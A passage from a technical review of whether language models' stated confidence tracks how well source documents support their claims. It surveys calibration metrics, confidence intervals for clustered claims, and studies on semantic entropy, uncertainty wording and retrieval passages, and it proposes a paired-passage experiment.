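An analyst can label each claim as supported when E passes a cut-off, then use AUROC instead of correlation to measure how well V ranks supported claims above unsupported ones. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) evaluates several uncertainty scores against such labels, but its premise is a reference answer, so the labels indicate correctness rather than support by a document.

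The AUROC depends on the cut-off for E, because the cut-off sets which claims count as supported. With both Harwick Bridge passages, the claim about the cost has an E of 0.64, so it counts as supported at a cut-off of 0.6. V then ranks two of the three pairs of supported and unsupported claims correctly, and the AUROC is 0.67. At a cut-off of 0.7, the claim counts as unsupported, V ranks all four pairs correctly, and the AUROC is 1.

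Larger samples do not remove the problem. In the example with 90 claims at 0.95 and 10 at 0.60, the AUROC is a perfect 1 if the cut-off labels only the 10 claims with the lowest E as unsupported. If it labels the lower half as unsupported, the AUROC is 0.60, not much better than chance. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) reports a similar sensitivity for two other ranking measures when text-similarity scores, not entailment probabilities, determine which answers are correct. The choice of cut-off matters less when nearly every E is close to 0 or 1.

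AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that AUROC fell for most of 15 confidence measures when they combined questions with different numbers of right answers. They used reference answers to label correctness. Reporting AUROC separately for each type of question would be the equivalent precaution for V and E.

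Expected calibration error (ECE), unlike AUROC, takes the level of V into account. But if the labels come from a judge, ECE compares V with how often that judge accepts a claim as supported. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated to support (S), so careful readers would find 90% of the claims with a V of 0.9 supported. The share that the judge labels as supported is:

0.9 × a + 0.1 × b

Here a is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and b is the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. On SciFact, Goo and colleagues found values of 0.46 and 0.08 for GPT-4o, and 0.25 and 0.03 for DeBERTa. If these rates held for the model's claims, GPT-4o would label 42% of them as supported and DeBERTa 23%. The model would then seem overconfident by 48 or 67 percentage points, even though its stated confidence matched the share of claims that were actually supported. Training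 it to reduce this ECE would teach it to predict the judge's verdicts. Even a perfect judge's labels would show only whether a claim is supported, not whether it is true, as the DiCaprio claim showed.

### How precise is a correlation?

A correlation from a sample of claims is an estimate. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a Pearson correlation r from n independent claims is to convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3). If r is 0.40 and n is 100, z is 0.424 and its standard error is 0.102. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to r gives a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.55. With the same r and 400 claims, the interval narrows to about 0.31 to 0.48.

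Pohle and colleagues warn that common approximations of this kind are inaccurate for Spearman and Kendall correlations, and they provide methods that also allow for ties. The bootstrap is another option. It repeatedly resamples the data and measures how much the correlation changes.

Claims from one answer are not independent, however. A model that knows a subject well may state high confidence in all five claims about it, and one detailed article may support all five. Survey statisticians estimate the loss of information with the design effect, for which *GYROval* (2026) gives the formula:

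design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of claims per answer and ρ is how strongly the values within an answer correlate. With 20 answers of five claims each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 100 claims carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. The interval around 0.40 widens to about 0.12–0.62. The formula applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide for a correlation.

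A better method is to resample whole answers, as the Python library *evalci* (2026) does with any group of related items. From 20 answers, the program draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the claims in each. It computes the correlation, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If several answers share a source document or topic, it should draw whole documents or topics instead. Vardi and Sedoc's intervals are probably too narrow because they resampled individual questions, and their 100 questions came from only 22 topics. Their interval for Llama 3.1 8B starts at 0.023, so a wider one might well include zero.

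Resampling cannot make up for having too few answers. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for standard errors that allow for clustering, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8 to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that intervals based on a normal approximation also fail in small evaluations with clustered questions. Adding answers usually helps more than adding claims per answer. With the same ρ of 0.3, 100 claims are equivalent to about 77 independent claims if they come from 50 answers, but only about 45 if they come from 20.

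### What to report

- a plot of V against E, and a plot of their differences against their means
- the Spearman correlation, its largest possible value, and the share of claims at the most common V
- a 95% interval from resampling whole answers, or whole documents if answers share them
- the numbers of claims, answers and documents
- the concordance coefficient, if V and E are meant to estimate the same thing
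- the AUROC at several cut-offs, if the analysis turns E into labels
- any ECE against those labels, described as agreement with the named judge.

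## What have comparisons found so far?

A direct test would correlate the stated confidence (V) in each of a set of claims with the claim's entailment probability (E), using a source document as the premise. None of the studies below reports that correlation. The small comparison by Meyer and colleagues has the closest design. It checked V against Wikipedia articles, but the judge gave labels instead of probabilities, and only five claims contradicted an article. The other studies replace the document with a database, more answers from the same model, or the model's token probabilities. The further a study departs from the direct test, the less we can infer from its results about documents.

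### Checking claims against databases

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, built a verifier, a program that checks what language models say about compounds and crystals. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B each answered 528 prompts. The verifier picks out statements it can check, such as a molecular formula, a crystal's space group (a label for its symmetry) or a formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), and looks up the value in a database such as PubChem. A formula has to match exactly, while a formation energy only has to be close.

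An answer's trust score is the share of its checked claims that pass, so an answer with four checked claims and one failure scores 0.75. The models also stated the probability that their main claim was correct (V). For the 958 items with both scores, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.139 for V and 0.093 for the trust score.

Both figures compare a score with correctness (T). Polat and colleagues do not report a correlation between the two scores, and it cannot be worked out from the ECEs. Suppose each score gives 0.9 to half of 100 claims and 0.7 to the other half. If both scores give 0.9 to the same 50 claims, and 45 of those and 35 of the others are true, both ECEs are 0 and the correlation is 1. Now suppose instead that each of the four possible pairs of scores occurs for 25 claims. All 25 claims with two high scores are true, as are 20 in each mixed group and 15 in the group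 with two low scores. Both ECEs are still 0, but the correlation is 0.

The models were overconfident at some levels of V and underconfident at others. V averaged 0.87, and 83% of the claims were correct. If V had been too high at every level, the ECE would have equaled the difference between those two numbers, about 0.04, but it was 0.139.

The trust score had an advantage because the correctness labels came from the same databases that the verifier consults. Polat and colleagues assigned those labels without running the verifier, but a gap or a convention in a database can affect both the labels and the score. For example, the reference database lists computed values for band gaps, an electronic property of materials. These are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts below measured values, which the models mostly gave. A check against the database alone flagged 116 band gaps as errors, but 107 of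 them were correct experimental values. These were true claims that the source did not support, like the claim that DiCaprio stars in *Inception*.

The trust score is an imperfect stand-in for E in other ways too. For about 41% of the claims it could check, the verifier consulted no record and tested only the claim's form, such as whether a formula was well formed. It also scored every checkable claim in an answer, while V applied to the main claim, which departs from the alignment rule. Its verdicts were often wrong. It flagged 92% of the incorrect formulas, but only 51% of the formulas it flagged were incorrect. It flagged only 31% of the incorrect formation energies.

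Even so, this is the only larger study that uses a check from outside the model. It also avoids the shortage of errors that limited Meyer and colleagues, since the error rate for formulas rose from 0% for the best-known compounds to 58% for the most recent ones. Polat and colleagues have released their data and code, so someone may be able to compute the missing correlation. Most answers contain only a few checkable claims, so many trust scores are tied, which would limit how high the correlation could be.

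### Comparing answers with each other

A model's other answers are easier to obtain than a suitable document, and several studies use them in its place. A common measure is semantic entropy, which is high when a model's answers to one question spread over many meanings. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, illustrate it with a model that names Cambridge as Charles Babbage's birthplace five times and London twice. The entropy is:

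−(5/7) log₂(5/7) − (2/7) log₂(2/7) = 0.86

If all seven answers agreed, it would be 0. But Babbage was probably born in London, so "Cambridge" would get a low E when checked against a good biography, however often the model repeated it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 open models and reported correlations between V and semantic entropy for 20 of them. The 20 are ten base models, trained only to continue text, and their instruction-tuned versions, all from the Llama and Mistral families. The models answered TriviaQA questions, which come without a passage, and CoQA questions, which are about a passage in the prompt. Each model gave five answers to each question, each with a confidence from 0 to 10.

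A DeBERTa NLI model decided which of the five answers had the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues then correlated the average of the five confidence values with negative semantic entropy, so a positive correlation means confidence was higher when the answers agreed. The table gives the average Pearson correlation over ten models, with the range in brackets.

| | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.19 (−0.03 to 0.36) |
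| Instruction-tuned models | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.25) | 0.40 (0.15 to 0.59) |

On TriviaQA, the instruction-tuned models' confidence clearly had some relation to the consistency of their answers. The correlations are similar to the 0.22 to 0.64 that Vardi and Sedoc found between V and the stability of a model's recommendations. On CoQA, most models' confidence had almost no relation to consistency.

The prompts may have lowered all these correlations, because their example answers had randomly chosen confidence values. One CoQA prompt shows 10, 1, 0 and 4 in a row. A model that imitates the examples will produce partly random numbers. Base models are especially likely to do this because they were trained to continue patterns, so their low correlations are hard to interpret.

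The entropy scores may also contain noise. Zhang and colleagues summed the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, rather than counting the answers, and then averaged the negative logarithms of these sums. Any particular long wording has a low probability, so five long answers that mean the same thing can have a higher entropy than five short answers that disagree.

The study used an NLI model, DeBERTa, only to sort answers into groups, so it contains no entailment probability to compare with V. The confidence values are also averaged over all the answers to a question, so they don't belong to single claims. For example, if a model states 9 for Cambridge three times and 9 for London twice, the average of 9 describes neither answer.

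CoQA could be used for a direct test. An NLI model could take each passage as the premise and the language model's answer, rewritten as a full sentence, as the hypothesis. In this study, the NLI model received only the answers.

### Does agreement between answers stand in for support?

If answers that agree with each other also tend to agree with outside sources, a correlation between V and sample consistency would be a useful sign that V tracks support. Polat and colleagues provide some evidence on whether they do. They also computed semantic entropy over eight answers to each prompt and flagged claims where it was high. The table shows how well these flags identified claims that were wrong according to the databases.

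| Type of claim | Share of wrong claims flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 93% | 31% |
| Formation energy | 57% | 51% |
| Space group | 20% | 27% |

Wrong formulas usually changed from one answer to the next, so high entropy flagged nearly all of them. But with about 22% of formulas wrong, the figures imply that it also flagged more than half of the correct ones. For space groups, the method missed four errors in five. Even with the same models, checking sample consistency can therefore detect missing support fairly well for one kind of claim and be nearly useless for another.

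Multiplying the two relationships does not give the answer. Suppose V has a Pearson correlation of 0.4 with sample consistency, and sample consistency has a correlation of 0.5 with support. The correlation between V and support must lie between these limits:

ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Here a and b are the two known correlations. If they are 0.4 and 0.5, the limits are −0.59 and 0.99. Their product, 0.2, is correct only if V has no linear relation to support once consistency is held fixed. That condition could easily fail, for instance if a model states high confidence about famous subjects, because documents about famous subjects tend to be more complete.

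### Does cautious wording follow consistency?

People often judge a model's confidence from its wording, since most answers don't include a confidence number. Researchers can have another language model rate how sure a sentence sounds, called its decisiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) uses a rating prompt in which "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France" has a decisiveness of 0.689. Work on faithful expression of uncertainty tests whether decisiveness matches the model's internal confidence, often measured by sample consistency. This differs from the direct test because it uses decisiveness instead of V and consistency instead of E.

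In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on PopQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-5 rated the decisiveness of each answer and, as the NLI judge, decided whether each of 20 further answers contradicted it. The model's confidence in a claim was 1 minus the share of contradictions. This resembles the score 1 − C, which counts an answer that doesn't address the claim as agreeing with it.

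For an answer with a single claim, the faithfulness score is 1 minus the absolute difference between decisiveness and confidence, so a perfect match scores 1. Eikema and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, each covering a tenth of the scale, and averaged the groups' scores with equal weight. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 and its score in each group therefore equals the average confidence there, which ranges from near 0 to near 1 across the groups.

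With an ordinary prompt, the three models scored 0.52 to 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59. Eikema and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on its own answers, after adding phrases that matched each answer's consistency, such as "very likely" for a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. When the phrases were part of the sentence rather than added at the end, the scores rose to between 0.71 and 0.79.

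That training used no source documents, and the 13-billion-parameter model still answered only 22% of the PopQA questions correctly. A model can learn to report how much its own answers vary without learning what documents support. The new wording might still agree better with E, since the same model now attached "impossible" or "almost impossible" to about 54% of its answers, most of which were wrong. But the training would also teach a model to label a false answer as certain if the model gave that answer every time.

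Gani and colleagues studied seven reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, on five datasets of legal, scientific, mathematical and other reasoning problems. They analyzed individual steps. Starting just before a step, the model wrote ten new continuations, and the step's sample consistency was the share of these that were consistent with the original step. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the step's decisiveness. The table gives the Spearman correlations, averaged over models, tasks and prompts.

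| Compared with decisiveness | Single steps | Whole chains |
|---|---|---|
| Sample consistency | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Token-probability measure | 0.45 | 0.63 |

The token measure is high when the model gives most of the probability to one possible next word. It probably correlates more strongly with the judge's ratings partly because both depend on the wording of the same sentence. A sentence full of hedges and changes of direction may make more next words plausible, whatever its content. The low correlations with sample consistency seem more relevant to whether a step is supported, because sample consistency depends on whether new continuations reach a compatible step, even when the wording differs.

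Gani and colleagues also report faithfulness scores of 0.65 to 0.71 for decisiveness against sample consistency. These are higher than the 0.52 for ordinary models on PopQA, but they come from a revised score that averages only over the range of confidence that occurs. If consistency ran from 0.4 to 1, a model that always sounded certain would score about 0.7, so these scores are compatible with the near-absence of correlation in the table.

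Training can also make a model sound less decisive without lowering its internal confidence. Among checkpoints built on Llama-3.1-8B, the one trained on long reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.46 on graduate-level science questions, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary instruction-tuned one, but its internal confidence was slightly higher on two measures. Comparing this model's hedges with E would therefore partly measure its writing style.

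### More reasoning before the number

Stated confidence can become more informative when a model reasons for longer. Podolak and Verma gave 270 questions from five datasets to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They controlled how long it reasoned by cutting it off at a limit, or by adding "Wait" whenever it stopped too early. The model then gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage. For comparison, they computed semantic entropy from ten answers the model gave without reasoning, using GPT-4o-mini to group the answers by meaning. The table shows how well each score distinguished correct from incorrect answers, measured by AUROC.

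| Questions | V, no reasoning | V, about 200 tokens of reasoning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Facts (126) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics (134) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The ten short answers together used about as many tokens as the 200-token reasoning, so semantic entropy did better for a similar amount of computation. With much longer reasoning, V caught up, reaching an AUROC of about 0.88 over all the questions.

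The comparison is not quite like for like, because V refers to the answer the model gave after reasoning, while semantic entropy refers to the most common of the ten quick answers. After 200 tokens of reasoning, 55% of the model's answers were right, compared with 37% of the most common quick answers, so the two AUROCs come from different mixtures of right and wrong answers.

On factual questions, accuracy was 51% without reasoning and only 53% with 200 tokens of reasoning, but the AUROC of V rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Podolak and Verma suggest that reasoning brings up alternative answers and that the final percentage summarises them. In support, they found that a separate model could predict very similar confidence values from the reasoning text alone.

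They go further and argue that the model has no hidden information about its uncertainty until it explores alternatives in this way. A low AUROC for V does not establish this, because the model could have the information but fail to state it, as seems to happen in Gemma 3 4B.

This study also used no documents, since its labels came from reference answers. Its main lesson for a direct test is that researchers need to hold the amount of reasoning constant when they compare stated confidence with entailment probability, because the quality of a model's stated confidence can differ greatly between answering immediately and answering after several hundred tokens of reasoning.

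### Token probabilities as a contrast

Token probabilities can be compared with stated confidence (V) without a document or an outside judge. Zhang and colleagues did this on eight classification tasks, including grammar judgements, paraphrase detection and exam questions. Across all combinations of model, task and prompt, the average correlation between V and the probability of the chosen answer was only 0.135.

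Zhang and colleagues found a much larger correlation, 0.48, in the same data when they averaged both scores within each combination before correlating them. Combinations with high average token probabilities tended to have high average stated confidence, but that does not help anyone decide which of a model's answers to doubt. A study of V and E that plotted one point per model or topic could exaggerate the relationship in the same way.

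In tests on three models, Zhang and colleagues found that adding praise, criticism or irrelevant sentences to the start of the prompt also affected stated confidence. Average stated confidence rose from 8.4 to between 8.6 and 8.8 out of 10, while its average correlation with token probability fell from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18.

A further test with Qwen2.5-14B suggests that the choice of substitute can reverse the result. V correlated positively with token probability in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt, but negatively with reversed entropy in 11 of them. This may be because, for the entropy comparison, the model rated every option separately and V was the average of those ratings. A model that is sure of one option out of four should give about 10 to that option and 0 to the rest, for an average of about 2.5. An unsure model that gives 5 to all four has a higher average of 5.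 The negative correlations therefore do not show that V falls when a model is more certain of its chosen answer.

### The results side by side

The rows run roughly from the closest substitute for the direct test to the most distant.

| Study | Checked against | Unit | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Wikipedia article | Claim | Claude Sonnet 5, with some labels corrected by hand | AUROC of V 0.88 for supported over contradicted claims |
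| Polat and colleagues | Chemistry databases and rules of form | Main claim for V, whole answer for the trust score | Rule-based program | ECE 0.139 for V and 0.093 for the trust score; no correlation reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, written answers | Other answers by the same model | Question | DeBERTa, grouping answers | Pearson −0.15 to 0.25 on CoQA, −0.03 to 0.59 on TriviaQA |
| Podolak and Verma | Other answers by the same model | Question | GPT-4o-mini, grouping answers | AUROC for correctness 0.56 to 0.88 for V, 0.88 for semantic entropy |
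| Eikema and colleagues | Other answers by the same model | Answer | GPT-5, finding contradictions | Faithfulness of wording 0.52 to 0.53, or 0.71 to 0.79 after training |
| Gani and colleagues | New continuations by the same model | Reasoning step | Consistency check on ten continuations | Spearman 0.16 for steps, 0.10 for whole chains |
| Zhang and colleagues, classification | The model's token probabilities | Answer | None | Average Pearson 0.135 |

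## Does stated confidence change when the evidence changes?

The correlations so far all come from answers collected without deliberately changing the evidence, so something unrelated to the evidence, such as a subject's fame, could raise both stated confidence (V) and entailment probability (E).

An experiment can rule this out by keeping the claim fixed and changing only the passage. The claim's fame, difficulty and wording then cannot explain a change in V. Suggestibility should also largely cancel out, because the model sees the same claim every time. A score that depended only on the question's difficulty, like the one Xia and colleagues simulated, would not change.

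The model has to see the passage, so the experiment suits systems that answer from documents. It cannot show whether the confidence a model states when answering from memory tracks a document it was never given.

### How far should confidence fall?

For the claim that Leonardo DiCaprio stars in *Inception*, E should be high if the passage lists him in the cast. It should be near zero if the passage names only the director, or if the cast list has been altered to give his role to another actor. V should follow the same pattern if researchers ask the model whether the passage supports the claim. If they ask whether the claim is true, V should fall only for the altered cast list.

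For the question about truth, Bayes' rule shows how much V should change:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the passage if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose this ratio is 50 for a supporting passage, 1 for an irrelevant one and 1/50 for a contradicting one. A model that is 97% sure before reading the passage has odds of 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32. A contradicting passage divides those odds by 50, which gives 0.65, or a probability of 0.39. The table also gives the values for an unfamiliar claim that starts at 10%.

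| Passage | E | V for support | V for truth, familiar claim | V for truth, unfamiliar claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Irrelevant | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Contradicting | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

For the familiar claim, replacing the supporting passage with the irrelevant one lowers E by 0.96 and V for truth by only 0.03, and both changes are correct. The same replacement lowers V for truth by 0.75 for the unfamiliar claim. A study that measures V for truth could therefore find a strong or a weak response, depending on how much the model already knows. For the familiar claim, replacing the irrelevant passage with the contradicting one lowers V for truth by 0.58 but leaves E unchanged.

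### When the model answers afresh

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) changed the passage but let the model give a new answer each time. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science questions, trivia and school mathematics problems. The supporting passage was the explanation that came with the question, and the irrelevant passage was the explanation for another question in the same dataset. In the conflicting passage, every sentence contradicted the original. The mixed passage contained the original plus conflicting versions of half its sentences. The table gives the results for the science questions.

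| Passage | GPT-3.5: V | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-4o: V | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.670 | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Supporting | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| Irrelevant | 0.714 | 0.530 | 0.861 | 0.700 |
| Conflicting | 0.827 | 0.572 | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Mixed | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.977 | 0.905 |

Supporting passages raised V for both models on all three datasets. On the science questions, the irrelevant passages lowered V below its level with no passage, although under Bayes' rule they should make no difference. Some of this drop was justified, because the irrelevant text also made the models less accurate. When Kim and colleagues took the irrelevant passages from a different dataset, such as mathematics explanations for science questions, confidence and accuracy both moved back towards their levels with no passage. Models seem to ignore a passage more easily when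 it is clearly off topic.

These averages do not show how V changes for a fixed claim, because the average for the conflicting passages includes both cases where the model keeps its answer and cases where it switches. Suppose the question is which organelles turn food into energy in animal cells, and the conflicting passage names chloroplasts. If the model still answers "mitochondria", the passage contradicts its answer and E is low. If it switches to "chloroplasts", the passage supports its answer and E is high.

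GPT-3.5 solved 8% of the mathematics problems with no passage, and its average V was 0.74. With a conflicting explanation, it solved 2% and its average V rose to 0.93. The model probably copied many of the wrong solutions from the explanations, and an NLI judge would give a copied answer a high E. V may therefore have tracked how well the passage supported the answer quite closely, while becoming an even less accurate measure of whether the answer was correct.

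V can also change with features of the evidence that should not affect E. Kim and colleagues compared passages from a reputable source with passages from an anonymous post, both containing the correct answer. They made similar comparisons for detail, recency and experimental evidence. V was significantly higher for the stronger evidence across these comparisons. A reputable source justifies more confidence that a claim is true, but an anonymous passage can entail the claim just as fully.

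*Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024) provides earlier evidence. As a substitute for V, it uses the highest probability that a model assigns to any answer option, rather than the model's stated confidence. Models answered multiple-choice medical questions with no document, with an explanation of the correct answer, or with three documents from unrelated questions. The table shows the average confidence on correctly answered four-option questions from MedMCQA, with any documents placed before the question.

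| Model | No document | Supporting document | Three irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Only Llama 2 70B shows roughly the pattern expected of a model judging truth. Adding any document lowered the confidence of PMC-LLaMA, a model trained on medical texts, almost to 0.25, which means no preference. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that irrelevant documents rarely raise confidence, but Phi-3.5 is a clear exception. Each average covers only the questions the model answered correctly in that condition, so the columns may cover different sets of questions.

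### When the claim stays fixed

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) comes closer to the needed experiment. It used 240 pairs of a scene and a claim about it. For each pair, people had written one sentence that makes the claim more likely and another that makes it less likely. For example, wet ground and people carrying umbrellas mean it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. In separate conversations, the models stated the probability of the claim with neither sentence and with each one.

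Jhang tested 15 configurations (combinations of a model and its settings), most of them on 120 of the pairs. In all 15, V moved in the expected direction on average. V was 32 to 58 percentage points higher after the strengthening sentence than after the weakening one, depending on the configuration. The table shows the average changes for six of the configurations, in percentage points.

| Model | Strengthening sentence | Weakening sentence | Moved as expected | Moved the opposite way |
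|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | +14.4 | −25.6 | 55% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | +15.9 | −21.3 | 66% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | +17.8 | −17.3 | 75% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | −18.6 | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | −24.7 | 83% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | +27.9 | −28.7 | 85% | 5% |

This is good evidence that stated confidence responds to the content of new evidence. A general reaction to extra text would push V the same way after both sentences, so it could not produce the gap.

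Some movements in the opposite direction were probably noise. When Jhang repeated the same request, V changed by an average of 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9.6 for Qwen3-8B. Other movements were arguably reasonable. In one pair, someone plays a blue guitar and the claim is about practising before a concert. The added words "on a stage" are labelled as strengthening the claim, but Qwen3.5-4B lowered its probability from 95% to 10%. A person playing on a stage may well be giving the concert already.

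The results do not show whether V tracks E, because Jhang used no NLI judge. The added sentences also may not entail or contradict the claim. For example, a festival makes rain less likely but does not rule it out, so E might hardly change. The model knows nothing about each scene beyond what is in the prompt, so the experiment resembles the unfamiliar claim in the first table. V would probably move less for claims that the model already knows to be true.

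Jhang also tested whether the wording of the evidence matters by presenting the same sentence either as something the model had learned or as something that "someone said". The hearsay version reduced the average movement by a fairly small 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. A statement isn't necessarily true because someone made it, so a strict judge's E could fall much further. In a few cases hearsay reversed the direction of the change. For a scene with college football players, Gemma 4 26B lowered its probability from 80% to 0% when told that the players were all 10 years old, but raised it to 100% when told that someone had said so.

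The way researchers ask for the probability can also change how far V moves. In one version, the model gave five estimates with weights, and Jhang took the weighted average. This produced far fewer values near 0% and 100%, but also cut the average movement by 43% for Qwen3-8B and 68% for OLMo-2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no clear change. A weak response to evidence in a small model may therefore come partly from the answer format.

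### When passages disagree

A retrieval system usually gives the model several passages at once, and some may be wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this in *NOVA*, using noisy passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Llama-3.1-8B saw only the passage with the correct answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.09 over four question sets. Adding two passages that supported wrong answers raised it to between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on the order of the passages. On the two question sets for which *NOVA* plots average confidence, the models made more mistakes but stated about the same confidence.

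They also tested Llama-3.1-8B with only false passages. Its AUROC was 0.42, so wrong answers tended to get a higher V than right ones. With only irrelevant passages, the AUROC was 0.74. The false passages probably lowered the AUROC because they supported the wrong answers taken from them and contradicted right answers from memory. If so, V depended on whether the passages supported an answer, which made it a misleading measure of whether the answer was true.

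Unhelpful passages can also change the model's stated confidence (V) when the judge's entailment probability (E) should stay the same. The two unhelpful passages that raised confidence in Liu and colleagues' tests would leave E unchanged if E is the highest entailment probability across the passages.

### Training a model to respond differently

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how a model should respond:

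- If the passages contradict each other, it should rely on its own knowledge.
- If some are irrelevant, it should answer as though they were absent.
- If none is helpful, it should again rely on its own knowledge.

To teach these rules, Liu and colleagues had each model write several responses to questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts. In each response, the model had to judge how useful each passage was, and how useful the whole set was, before giving an answer and a confidence. They kept the responses in which the model judged the passages correctly and followed the rules. From these, they chose the ones with confidence closest to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one. They then fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 of its own responses.

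The table gives averages over four models with seven or eight billion parameters and four question sets.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Full training, with judgements of the passages | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Training on the answers and confidence values alone brought no improvement, so the written judgements seem to matter. But an ECE of 0.30 is still high, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by about five percentage points.

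In one example, a question about *The Simpsons* came with three passages that named three different planets. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B answered with a wrong planet and a stated confidence of 80%. After training, its response mentioned that the passages disagreed and gave a confidence of 10%.

This training could make V agree less with E even as it makes V a better predictor of whether an answer is correct. In the *Simpsons* example, each planet has one passage that supports it, so a maximum E would be high for any of the three answers, while V is now low. V and E also differ under the rule for unhelpful passages, which has a well-informed model stay confident when E is near zero. Liu and colleagues trained their models to judge correctness, and a model trained to judge support would need different rules.

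### A minimal paired experiment

A direct test needs one claim and three passages: one that supports the claim, one that refutes it, and one that leaves it open. The passages should be as similar as possible in length and wording. The VitaminC dataset already has supporting and refuting sentences for many of its claims, so researchers would only have to add the third. In the table's example, researchers ask two invented models how likely a careful reader is to find support for the claim that the fictional Harwick Bridge opened in 1934.

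| Passage | E | V from model A | V from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Harwick Bridge, which Elena Moor designed, opened in 1934. | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| The Harwick Bridge, which Elena Moor designed, crosses the River Elling. | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| The Harwick Bridge, which Elena Moor designed, opened in 1952. | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.85 |

From the first passage to the second, E falls by 0.95. V falls by 0.82 for model A but only 0.05 for model B, which still states 88% confidence after the support is removed. Model B's three values nevertheless have a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with E, so the main result should be the size of the change in V compared with the change in E.

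Correlating the change in E with the change in V across many claims would not help much either. If every swap removes all the support, E falls by about 0.95 every time, so there is almost no variation to correlate with the change in V. It is better to report the average change in E and in V, and the share of claims for which V fell.

Researchers should put each passage in a new conversation, with the same claim and question. They should repeat each request several times and average the results, because stated confidence can change by several points even when the prompt stays the same. People should confirm which passages support the claim. Researchers should keep every confirmed case, even where the judge's entailment probability did not change, because dropping those cases would hide the judge's errors.

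The experiment also needs a control that replaces the supporting passage with another supporting passage, worded differently. V should hardly change. If it falls as much as it does with the passage about the river, the fall in both cases is probably due to the change of text rather than the loss of support. In Jhang's study, 120 pairs were usually enough to estimate the average change to within about three percentage points, so a few hundred claims would probably be enough here.

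Researchers should decide in advance what result would count against tracking. One reasonable choice is an average fall in stated confidence of less than 0.2 when the judge's entailment probability falls by at least 0.8 and readers agree that the support is gone. The whole 95% interval for the average fall in stated confidence should lie below 0.2, so that a chance result from a small or noisy sample doesn't count against tracking.

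For the question about truth, the same small fall would count against tracking only if the claims were unfamiliar to the model. Researchers can identify unfamiliar claims by first asking for V with no passage. If V starts at 10%, rises to 85% with a supporting passage and stays at 85% with an irrelevant one, the model has failed the test. If V starts at 97% and stays there with an irrelevant passage, the model has responded correctly, even though E has fallen to almost zero.

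## What can create or hide a correlation?

Changing only the passage rules out most other explanations, but this works only when the model has a passage to read. To study the confidence a model states from memory, researchers have to compare many claims that also differ in subject, difficulty and wording. Each of these can be a confound, meaning a factor other than support that affects stated confidence (V), entailment probability (E) or both. Confounds can create a correlation between V and E or hide one.

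### Difficulty and topic

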